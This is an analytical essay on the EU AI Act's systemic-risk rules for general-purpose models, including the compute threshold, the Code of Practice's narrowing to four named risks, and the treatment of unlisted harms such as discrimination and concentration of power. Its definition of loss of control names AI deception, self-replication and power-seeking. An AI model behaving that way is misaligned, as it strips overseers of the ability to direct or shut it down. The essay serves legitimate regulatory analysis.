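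Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines give no clear basis for including ESM3. That is slightly too strong, because the guidelines allow for a model that fails the usual test but "exceptionally" shows significant generality. The mention of biological sequences is also weaker evidence than it seems, since legislators may have been thinking of a general chatbot that accepts them. Still, the Commission would have to take an unusual step to include ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues see designation as the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with revised guidelines. They also discuss amending the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to be designated, and using other laws, such as export controls.

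Recital 110 expressly names the danger that ESM3 allegedly poses. The case for covering narrow models that cause structural harm is weaker. For example, the guidelines exclude a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its training took 10^24 operations. The systemic-risk rules would therefore not apply to such a model even if every hospital and court in Europe relied on it.

### A threshold from 2023

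The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus on AI, still sets the threshold at 10^25, and there is no sign of a change since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a threshold that had kept up with the frontier since late 2023 would now be about 64 times as high.

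The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. Under Article 51 it must do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold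 within months.

An outdated threshold broadens the category, bringing more providers under the duties, including some whose models are popular but not exceptionally capable. Any help this gives with structural harm may not last. The presumption is that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, so a provider well behind the frontier has a growing chance of rebutting it. A higher threshold would remove the presumption for every model below it.

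### What the category misses

Companies often keep a model for years after better ones appear, because replacing it costs money and the old one works. A bank might still run its loan checks in 2029 on a frontier model from 2025. By then the model may have dropped out of the class, as in the "moving target problem" that Hacker and colleagues describe. Exactly how a model leaves the class is unclear, because the reassessment procedure in Article 52 covers only models the Commission has designated. Hacker and colleagues add that if progress stalls and many models perform about equally well, it becomes hard to tell which are the "most advanced".

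Other harms come from several models at once. Hacker and colleagues give the example of financial firms whose models learned from similar data, so they all sell at the same moment and make a market panic worse. Hiring could work the same way. If five providers each supply a fifth of the screening tools, and all five models undervalue the same applicants, switching tools will not help those applicants. Yet each model affects only a fifth of the market, no provider can easily test the others' models, and Article 51 classifies models one at a time. The loss of junior copywriting jobs is even harder to trace to a single model, because it would happen even if every publisher used a different chatbot.

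Harms also tend to appear in finished products, while the duties apply to models. Suppose a model scores CVs out of 100 and gives one group of equally good applicants 1 point less on average. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference is barely visible in a test of the model. But if an employer interviews everyone above a cut-off that 5% of the other group's applicants pass, only about 4% of the disadvantaged group will get an interview, which is roughly a fifth fewer. The model's provider did not choose the cut-off and may not know about it, while the software firm can see the cut-off but did not train the model.

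The Act connects the two levels a little by letting a software firm that builds on a general-purpose model complain to the Commission that the model's provider has broken its duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel. That channel is for companies that build AI systems, so a rejected applicant cannot use it.

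### Is the threshold only a filter?

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it was not meant to measure harm to society. A regulator with limited staff needs a simple way to choose whom to supervise, and companies need to know whether they will be supervised before they pay for training. Hacker and colleagues accept this reasoning despite their criticism, and their proposed rewrite of the Act leaves room for thresholds.

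The reply convincingly defends having a simple threshold, but it does not explain why the threshold should measure compute alone. Compute is a sensible filter for dangers that grow with capability, such as help with making a weapon. Dependence on one supplier and bias repeated across thousands of employers grow mainly with use, so a filter for those harms would count users. Counting users is difficult, as the hiring example shows, but Annex XIII already contains a user threshold.

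The Commission could give a model's reach more weight without a new law, because Article 52 lets it update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act. But in February 2026, LexisNexis reported that the items the Commission was setting aside included "systemic-risk criteria", presumably those in Annex XIII.

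## How did the Code of Practice arrive at four named risks?

The Act defines systemic risk but leaves it to codes of practice to list the dangers providers should test for. Under Article 56, a code should identify the "type and nature" of systemic risks, and under recital 116 it should help establish a taxonomy of them. The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the first code. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, and the first draft alone received 354 written responses.

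The chairs published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. Across these versions, the list of risks that every signatory must assess shrank from six to five to four. The final list no longer includes large-scale discrimination, which was the entry closest to a structural harm.

### From six risks to four

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., November 2024) named six risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Signatories could add others, such as mass surveillance or damage to economic stability, but did not have to. The chairs were still asking readers which criteria make a risk systemic, so they had listed the six risks before settling on the criteria.

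The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) listed five risks, still including discrimination. It had moved automated AI research into a category then called loss of human oversight, so it hadn't really dropped any risk. The chairs now explained their choices. Besides the conditions in Article 3(65), they had considered whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a model's provider can assess it, and whether anyone had shown that such an assessment works.

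This draft also described discrimination more fully. It added as examples the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and models that pass illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products built on them. This is almost exactly the hiring case, in which applicants face the same bias at one employer after another. The draft lists discrimination among the five risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic, although some accounts date its downgrading to this draft.

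In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept four risks on the mandatory list and moved "risk to non-discrimination" to an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration". The chairs wanted the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other rules dealt better with some serious risks they had considered earlier. The rules they had in mind were the Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms.

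In the table below, "mandatory" means every signatory had to assess the risk, and "optional" means the draft only suggested considering it. "Must consider" means signatories have to take the risk into account when they look for systemic risks beyond the four.

| Risk | Nov 2024 | Dec 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | mandatory | mandatory | mandatory | mandatory |
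| Cyber offence | mandatory | mandatory | mandatory | mandatory |
| Loss of control | mandatory | mandatory | mandatory | mandatory |
| Automated AI research | mandatory | within loss of control | within loss of control | within loss of control |
| Manipulation | mandatory | mandatory | mandatory | mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | mandatory | mandatory | optional | must consider |
| Privacy | optional | optional | optional | must consider |
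| Environment | optional | optional | optional | must consider |
| Reliance on a few models | absent | optional | absent | must consider "concentration of power" |
| Public mental health | absent | absent | absent | must consider |

Further risks were not entirely optional in the third draft, because a signatory had to select any that were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the signatory itself decided whether a risk met those conditions.

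The table also doesn't show how the entry on manipulation changed between drafts. In the first draft, it covered large-scale misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", none of which requires a manipulator. The second of the six test cases, a chatbot that fills the web with small errors, could therefore have come under it. In December the chairs rewrote the entry around deliberate campaigns such as election interference. In March they rewrote it again around techniques that distort a person's decisions, using the Commission's guidance on prohibited AI practices as a benchmark. They described the March changes only as refining and expanding the descriptions. Two of the test cases therefore lost their place on the mandatory list, one because it was removed and the chatbot case because the manipulation entry was redefined.

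The final text restored a duty to look for other risks and made it firmer than in any draft. Every signatory must list possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, economic security, public mental health and concentration of power, and then decide which are systemic. The chairs also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk.

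### The four definitions

Appendix 1.4 of the final text contains the list. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, define the four specified systemic risks as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** risks from enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, acquire or use such weapons and materials, or significantly increasing the damage they could do.
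- **Loss of control:** risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, power-seeking behaviour, and a model that creates or improves other AI on its own.
- **Cyber offence:** risks from enabling large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might do this by finding software vulnerabilities automatically or by letting attackers work at greater scale.
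- **Harmful manipulation:** risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the means are persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly over long conversations and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

All four fit the older categories of safety and security fairly well. Loss of control is mainly a failure of the model itself. The other three mostly concern what a model could help someone do, although the first also covers accidents, and the definition of manipulation does not require a malicious user.

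Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four whose definition mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights. It also contains the list's only remaining reference to discrimination, which concerns exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics such as ethnicity or disability. That would cover a scam aimed at elderly people but not a screening tool that marks down applicants with foreign names, because the tool is not used to persuade anyone.

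### The Commission's changing examples

The European Commission revised its published answers to common questions about general-purpose models while the chairs were drafting the Code. A version from late 2024, written between the first and second drafts, gave four examples of how systemic risks can appear: lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, problems controlling autonomous models, harmful discrimination at scale, and disinformation at scale.

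By the end of March 2025, the same sentence in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gave only the first two examples and no longer mentioned discrimination or disinformation. Both versions cite recital 110 for the examples, and the recital, which had not changed, still names bias and disinformation. The Commission's current answers name the same four risks as the Code, so disinformation has returned only in the narrower form of strategic distortion.

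With this edit, the Commission's public explanation of systemic risk narrowed at around the same time as the Code. The Commission made the change between the first draft and the end of March, but it is unclear from the surviving texts whether it came before or after the chairs' decision. The edit had no legal effect, since the two remaining examples are still only examples. But people who read the page in April 2025 would have got a different idea of systemic risk from those who read it in December.

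The European Commission kept the statement that models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks through their reach. It therefore still treated reach as a source of systemic risk, even though it dropped the two examples that depend most on reach.

### Who wanted what

In December the chairs presented discrimination as meeting their criteria, but in March they wrote that the Act's other chapters and other laws would handle some of the earlier candidates better. They stressed that they still considered those risks serious. They also said they had left room for providers to assess more risks later, because a fixed list might lock in too few risks while uncertainty was high.

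The AI Office questioned whether the list belonged in the Code. In a box in the second draft, it noted that systemic risk is a basic concept of the Act and must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. It suggested that the list "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines. The list stayed in the Code, so the most concrete account of systemic risk is in a voluntary document.

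It is hard to tell whether any company asked for discrimination to be dropped from the list of risks, because companies had workshops with the chairs and the drafts usually attribute objections to unnamed "stakeholders". Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, responded publicly to the first draft in *EU AI Act* (2024). It welcomed the text as an important step towards transparency, accountability and safe deployment, which shows support for drafting a code but not for any particular list of risks.

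In its response to the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, complained that the taxonomy listed discrimination last and in narrow terms, despite extensive research on bias in existing models. It also objected that the chairs had not addressed privacy or sexually abusive content. Privacy was in fact among the risks that signatories could choose to add, and the second draft added sexually abusive content to those optional risks.

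CDT's fullest criticism came after the third draft, when *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that providers would in practice not assess the optional risks. For a mandatory risk, a provider had to define a level it would consider unacceptable. A provider that never selected discrimination would not have to define such a level for it. Outside assessors would not correct the omission, because they had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified and had no duty to question its selection.

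Members of the European Parliament also objected in spring 2025. They had a particular interest because Parliament had helped write a definition that names fundamental rights, and appointed experts were now deciding how much of that definition providers had to act on.

### Arguments for the short list

The chairs' best argument is the specificity requirement. On the risk-level reading of Article 3(65), which is the better one, a risk counts only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models. The risk of a model helping someone build a weapon probably meets this test, because weaker models lack an expert's knowledge. Bias is common in old and new models alike. The second draft had also described discrimination as a risk from model "propensities", meaning a model's tendencies, whereas the Act refers only to capabilities.

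That argument has two weaknesses. Loss of control remained on the list even though it also depends heavily on propensities, such as deception and power-seeking. And many ordinary models also pose a risk of manipulation, which Hacker and colleagues group with discrimination and hallucinations as harms that a wide range of models can cause. One can defend treating manipulation differently because persuasiveness probably improves with capability, but that defense depends on an empirical comparison of the risks, which the chairs did not publish.

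CDT cited research that points the other way, finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understand the dialect better. If so, some bias gets worse as models improve and might meet the specificity requirement. The finding weakens the assumption that bias goes away as models improve, but it does not show that discrimination in general is a frontier risk, because it concerns one American dialect and model size is not the same as frontier capability.

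Another defence of the list is that providers can measure the four risks. A company can test whether its model finds software vulnerabilities, but it can hardly test whether a thousand employers will use the model fairly. The second draft included measurability among its criteria, and the third draft asked signatories to use their best efforts to track the mandatory risks quantitatively.

Difficulty of measurement is a poor reason for dropping discrimination in particular, however, because researchers can send a model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. The size of the eventual harm depends on later choices, such as an employer's cut-off score, but the harm from weapons also depends on later events, such as whether an attacker can obtain materials and avoid the police. Loss of control may be the hardest risk of all to measure, because there is no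 record of past cases to calibrate against. The final Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks on which scientific data are lacking, which makes it harder to justify leaving a risk out because the data are poor.

"International approaches" can support either side. Article 56 requires a code to take them into account, and Appendix 1.4 lists them as a basis for the four risks but does not specify which ones the chairs used. The second draft had named the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, a report by a United Nations advisory body and work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are prominent in recital 110's summary of international approaches, but so are harmful bias, disinformation and harm to privacy. The chairs can therefore use the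 summary to justify the risks they included, but not to justify leaving the others out.

CDT supported this point by citing the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which classed privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks, and called the Code's third draft an outlier. CDT was wrong to claim that the draft omitted environmental risk altogether, because the draft's optional list included it. The comparison also relies on the word "systemic", which has a different meaning in the report than in the Act. The report's 2026 edition then dropped both topics, which weakened the consensus CDT had cited. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the report and one of the Code's working groups, and both the report and the Code have come to concentrate on frontier capabilities.

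The remaining argument for a short list is proportionality. For each named risk, a provider has to develop scenarios of how the harm could happen, run evaluations, decide what level of risk is acceptable and put safeguards in place. A list of fifteen risks might spread a safety team so thin that it handles all of them badly. This is a serious concern, especially for smaller companies, but the Code's principle of proportionality already scales effort to risk. If the Code had named discrimination, a provider that found little danger of it could have recorded a short analysis and moved on, but it would still have had to do that analysis.

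### Arguments for naming rights and society

Article 3(65) does not rank its five protected interests. Critics of the list ask why the chairs gave some of these interests a named risk and left others to a provider's judgement. CDT cited two other provisions of the Act to support this criticism. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, including breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The Commission may also write its own technical rules where official standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. CDT argued that it would be odd if a standard could fail on those grounds but a code could not.

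On the first point, the chairs can reasonably reply that the five interests are things a risk can damage and the four named risks are ways of damaging them, so the two lists do not have to match one to one. A pandemic started with a model's help would harm health, security and society, and manipulation could harm fundamental rights. The Code therefore does not need a separate entry for each interest, even though the definition gives them equal standing. The Act also does not require a provider to treat everything it must report afterwards as a systemic risk in advance.

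One of CDT's objections went too far. It complained that the draft made a risk pass two tests. The model had to be in the class, and the risk had to be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Both tests come from the Act. A code that ignored the second would have rewritten the Act's definition, which is the same fault that critics found in the short list. CDT's preferred approach, which looks at the scale of a model's impact, would need an amendment to the Act or a court willing to read the definition broadly.

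The reply does not work for the chairs' second reason, that other laws would do better. Article 3(65) does not exclude risks that another law already covers. Every EU country has laws against hacking and terrorism, and the chairs rightly kept cyberattacks and biological weapons anyway. Coverage by other laws could be a sensible reason to give a risk lower priority, but only if those laws do cover it.

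Other EU laws cover discrimination only patchily. CDT reviewed them and found that most bind someone other than the model's provider. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeepers" and does not require an assessment of fundamental rights. The GDPR protects personal data, but how far it applies to a trained model depends on the case.

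The Act's high-risk rules come closest, since they require the software firm behind a CV-screening tool to check its data for bias. But the firm has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through its system's design or by giving technical information. It could respond to a bias inside the underlying model by correcting the scores, adding a human check or buying a different model, so CDT slightly overstated the problem when it concluded that the rules would not cover such a bias. However, the firm might not know that it needs to do any of this. The third draft required model providers to document how they detect bias but, as CDT noted, did not require them to share that information with the firms building on the model.

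Since the chairs made their decision, the Digital Omnibus on AI has delayed the high-risk rules, which were supposed to handle discriminatory hiring tools. Those rules therefore do not yet bind anyone who makes such tools.

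## What must a provider do about a risk that is not on the list?

The Code's short list does not limit what the Act requires. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* obliges every provider of a model with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", without naming any particular risk. The duty covers risks from a model's development and use as well as its release, which matters for structural harms because most of them come from use.

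Article 55 does not define "at Union level", so a provider might argue that one small country's reliance on its model is too local to count. It also does not prescribe a method. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page gives only examples, such as policies that make people in the company accountable, monitoring after release, and cooperation with others in the value chain. Providers that sign the Code follow its much more detailed procedure, while those that do not must find another adequate way to meet the same duty.

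### From a long list to a short one

The Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to put the four specified risks through a full analysis. For other risks, Measure 2.1 requires them to list those that "could stem from the model and be systemic", study the characteristics of each, and decide which are systemic.

The list must draw on the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the five protected interests in the Act's definition. The appendix adds about a dozen examples, including concentration of power. Signatories "will draw upon" these examples, so a provider could argue that it need only list those it thinks its own model could cause. But the Code calls for a good-faith reading in light of its purpose, which favours listing them all, as a cautious provider would.

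Signatories must also consider what they know about similar models, past incidents, and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel, including anything these bodies publish. This gives the AI Office some influence over which unlisted risks signatories consider. If it published a study of hospitals' dependence on a few AI companies, every signatory would have to take the study into account when compiling its list of risks.

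Appendix 1.2 then sets out what to look for in each risk. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the Act's conditions on specificity, market impact and spread. Six more are "contributing" characteristics, which inform the decision:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise quickly;
- it can set off other risks;
- it is hard or impossible to reverse;
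- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not specify how many of the six characteristics a risk needs or how to weigh them. Reach and irreversibility fit structural harms well, but speed and a small number of actors describe a cyberattack much better than the slow disappearance of junior jobs.

Signatories also examine the possible sources of each risk. Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 features of how a model is set up, released and used. These include discriminatory bias, a tendency to produce false information, and the number of business users and end-users. A provider therefore cannot ignore reach or bias. But a risk that comes only from reach still does not meet the specificity requirement.

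### Concentration of power, step by step

The Code does not define "concentration of power". The phrase could mean that businesses and public bodies come to depend on a few AI companies, or that a small group uses very capable AI to dominate an economy or a government. The second meaning is easier to connect to frontier capabilities, such as automating AI research. A provider that considers only the first meaning is therefore more likely to exclude the risk.

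Suppose a provider expects hospitals across the EU to build their record-keeping on its new frontier model. It could hardly leave concentration of power off its first list of risks, because the appendix names that risk. The contributing characteristics also suggest that the risk is systemic, because it grows with the model's reach, hospitals would struggle to switch once they had retrained staff and moved their data, and one company's outage or price rise would affect them all.

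The provider must then decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and this is the step where it could most easily conclude that the risk is not systemic. It could argue that hospitals would depend just as much on a weaker model with the same market share. This argument is reasonable on the risk-level reading of the Act, which counts only risks that are significantly higher in the most advanced models. The AI Office could reply that hospitals adopted the model because no weaker one could do the work. But a provider that had compared the two situations honestly would still have followed Measure 2.1.

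If the provider stops there, it has little left to do. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report for each model. Measure 7.3 requires them to describe in it their process for identifying risks of the five types, but does not expressly require a reason for each rejected risk. They must also keep track of "key decisions" in their assessment and show them to the AI Office on request.

A provider could choose to record more. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, includes concentration of power among the risks to review. The template's fictional company always analyses the four specified risks and selects others partly by whether they stem from its models' advanced capabilities. It also publishes its reasons for including or excluding each risk it considered in its model cards. Publishing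 these reasons goes further than the Code requires, though METR notes that the template may not fully adhere to the Code.

If the provider does identify concentration of power as a systemic risk, it has much more to do:

1. **Scenarios (Measure 2.2).** The provider writes down how the harm could happen. For example, it might double its prices after hospitals have abandoned their old software, or a fault might stop admissions in several countries at once.
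2. **Background information (Measure 3.1).** It gathers evidence that does not depend on the particular model. The suggested methods include market analyses, expert interviews and surveys of affected people, so the Code does have room for social research.
3. **Model evaluations (Measure 3.2).** It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods. The tests may cover the model's effects as well as its capabilities, but no test of a model alone will reveal how long a hospital needs to change supplier.
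4. **Modelling and estimation (Measures 3.3 and 3.4).** It works out the paths to harm and estimates probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
5. **Monitoring (Measure 3.5).** After release it collects evidence about the model in use, for instance through user feedback and talks with affected groups.
6. **Acceptance (Measures 4.1 and 4.2).** It decides whether the risk is acceptable under criteria that it wrote and justified itself, with a safety margin. It may go ahead only if the answer is yes.

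The provider can also lawfully stop at the acceptance stage. It might decide that dependence is acceptable as long as any hospital can export its records and move to a competitor within 90 days. The AI Office could question whether 90 days is short enough, but the Code contains no figure to judge it against.

### How the treatment differs from that of a listed risk

For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. In METR's template, a model reaches one cyber offence tier if it solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. Such a tier is much harder to write for dependence on a supplier, because market share is not a capability. For unlisted risks, Measure 4.1 therefore allows "other appropriate" criteria, such as the 90-day rule,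 where tiers are unsuitable.

| Stage | Specified risk, e.g. cyber offence | Unlisted risk, e.g. concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | automatic | only if the signatory concludes that the risk is systemic |
| Scenarios and analysis | mandatory | mandatory once identified |
| Acceptance criteria | measurable tiers based on capabilities | the same, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
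| Independent outside evaluation | mandatory, with exceptions | mandatory once identified, with the same exceptions |
| Model Report | results, estimates and justification | the same once identified; otherwise a description of the identification process |

Flexible criteria are sensible, since any required number would be arbitrary. The bigger difference arises when a company identifies its systemic risks. If it decides that a risk is systemic, it has to develop scenarios, run tests, bring in outside evaluators and possibly face a reason not to release its model, whereas otherwise it only writes a short explanation. Even an honest risk team will feel some pressure to decide that a risk is not systemic, especially when the legal test is as unclear as the specificity requirement.

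CDT complained that under the third draft, outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider has identified. That complaint still applies to the final text. But signatories must keep considering unlisted risks after release. They review their overall framework at least once a year. They must also update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to think their case that the model is acceptable no longer holds, for example because the model's use has changed materially. If hospitals adopted the model much faster than the provider had forecast, the provider might have to reconsider a risk it had dropped.

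### Earlier models as the baseline

Some requirements are lighter for a risk on which a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The provider does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly Model Report updates that the Code requires for the provider's most capable models.

The earlier model, called a safe reference model, must meet three conditions under Appendix 2.1. Its provider must have put it on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or taken it through the full assessment process. The signatory must know enough about the model's design and behaviour. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

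This rule can make an existing harm the baseline for later models. Suppose a chatbot from early 2025 left some users emotionally dependent on it. It could serve as a reference model even though nobody had assessed that risk under the Code. A successor with the same effect might then count as similarly safe, although the two together would affect more people than the first alone.

Small increases in risk can also add up. The Code lets signatories disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and a successor that completes the full process can become a reference model. If ten successive versions each raised a risk by 3%, the last would pose about 34% more risk than the original. Appendix 2 does not expressly require a provider to keep comparing new versions with the original.

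Several conditions limit the rule. The provider must still identify systemic risks for the new model, and must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario of harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The provider must have run at least one such benchmark, so it probably cannot use the rule for concentration of power, for which there may be no relevant benchmark. The provider must also know of no difference between the models, such as in their design or affordances, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk. A much larger expected user base might be such a difference, because Appendix 1.3 lists the number of users as a source of risk.

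A reference model can also lose its status. If researchers showed that the 2025 chatbot had seriously harmed its users' mental health, the provider would have reasonable grounds to doubt that the chatbot's risks were acceptable. The provider would then have six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped.

### Which remedies could reduce a structural harm?

The Code recognises three kinds of mitigation. Safety measures mostly change or restrict a model's behaviour, security measures protect the model from theft, and governance measures apply inside the company.

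Safety measures can help when the harm comes from what a model writes. A provider can train a chatbot to admit uncertainty, or to stop discouraging lonely users from ending a conversation. It can also reduce the model's bias in scoring job applicants. The Code suggests tools for other companies too, so the provider can give makers of screening software a kit for checking their products. These are substantial remedies for three of the six test cases.

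The suggested safety measures work much less well on dependence. One is to release a model first to vetted users only, which makes sense for a model that could help with weapons but would also leave fewer companies able to build on it. METR remarks in a footnote that letting outsiders use a model's AI research abilities may be useful against concentration of power. Publishing the model for anyone to download would reduce dependence further, but it would also make the safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks easier to remove.

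Security measures do almost nothing about structural harm, because a model that is fully protected from theft can still become indispensable. Governance measures can help indirectly. Commitment 8 of the Code, analysed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A board committee that asked about job losses might notice them earlier, but it would oversee only its own company's risk management and have no authority over competitors whose products were having the same effect.

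The strongest remedy is in Measure 4.2, which requires a signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks are not acceptable. Even that may do little about a structural harm. If one provider withdrew its chatbot to protect junior copywriters, the publishers would buy another. Withdrawing the hospitals' model would itself cause the disruption that made their dependence dangerous.

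Some effective remedies would have to apply to a whole market. A legislature could require record systems to work with any supplier's model, or a group of public hospitals could spread its contracts among several providers. The Code encourages companies to cooperate on risk assessment, for instance by sharing evaluation methods, but competitors that agreed to limit sales would risk breaking competition law. So a provider could follow the whole procedure honestly and still have no good remedy for job losses or dependence.

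### Signing the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Hacker and colleagues think that signing brings a presumption of conformity. So does CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which calls the presumption "a strong incentive" to sign (CSET, 2025).

Under Article 55, providers are presumed to comply only if they follow a harmonised standard, which is a formal European standard requested by the Commission, and only to the extent that the standard covers the obligation. A standard that dealt only with the four specified risks would therefore create no presumption about how a provider handles other risks. Until a standard is published, providers can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

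The European Commission's endorsement of the Code did not change this. On 1 August 2025 it found that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. That finding is about the Code and does not establish that any particular company has met its obligations.

Signing still has practical benefits. The European Commission says in its July 2025 guidelines that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that it may reduce a fine in light of commitments they have implemented. It expects other providers to explain how their own methods meet the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the obligations that chapter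 covers.

A provider that rules out an unlisted risk, such as concentration of power, after a careful analysis has good evidence that it complied. The Commission could still conclude that the risk was systemic and that the provider should have mitigated it under Article 55. If the provider had a presumption of compliance, the Commission would have to rebut it first. The difference may be smaller in practice, because an authority that mainly checks adherence to the Code will mainly check whether the provider followed the procedure.

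### Should companies decide what counts as a social risk?

The Code lets companies make the first judgement about whether a harm to society is a systemic risk, as the Act's vague definition already did, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. CSET raises a related concern, that providers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It sees one safeguard in that providers must set their criteria in advance, so they cannot quietly loosen them just before a launch. No similar safeguard applies when a company decides that a risk is not systemic, because it makes that decision before it needs any criteria.

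Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies present value judgements as technical findings. In one of her examples, GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, and OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena thinks this choice is defensible because it errs towards overestimating danger, but OpenAI's published account doesn't identify it as a choice. A finding that dependence on a provider is "not specific to high-impact capabilities" could also rest on unstated judgements, about which weaker model to use for comparison and how much extra risk is significant.

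It makes sense to let companies assess risks first, because they know their models and customers best, and the Act's high-risk rules also begin with the provider's own risk management. The objection to this isn't decisive, because the AI Office can overrule the company. Signatories must give the Office access to their unredacted frameworks and to their Model Reports, which they may redact only for national security. The Office can also demand further information and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

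These powers fit some harms better than others. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request mitigation measures where its own evaluation of a model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". To overrule a provider that had decided not to treat concentration of power as a systemic risk, the Commission would therefore have to show that the disputed definition covers it. Technical evaluation is also much better suited to discovering that a model can write malicious code than that hospitals cannot leave their supplier. During talks with the AI Office, the provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. That may be the more promising route for a harm with no obvious technical remedy.

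Staffing is a further constraint, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They must also deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and could reasonably put those first because a missed danger there could kill many people quickly. Outsiders can do little of the checking for them because signatories publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

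The objection is therefore stronger in practice than on paper. The law gives companies only the initial decision about an unlisted risk, but that decision may well be final, because companies barely have to explain it and the AI Office has no routine way to see it. Martino Lena proposes that the regulator own a public list of the points at which companies make value judgements. Each company would have to state its position, and the AI Office could compare them. Companies could still decline to treat dependence as a systemic risk, but the AI Office could see whether their reasons were incompatible.

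The AI Office could get part of this benefit without waiting for a new Code. It could ask every signatory why it rejected each example in Appendix 1.1, using the records of key decisions that signatories must already keep. Mätzler reports that in August 2026 the Office sent providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, so it has already used the necessary procedure.

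## Do actual structural harms pass the legal test?

A provider that rules out one of the Code's examples must apply the Act's definition to evidence about a particular harm, and so must the AI Office if it disputes the decision. Among other things, Article 3(65) requires them to decide whether the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whether it has a significant impact on the Union market, and whether it can spread at scale along the value chain.

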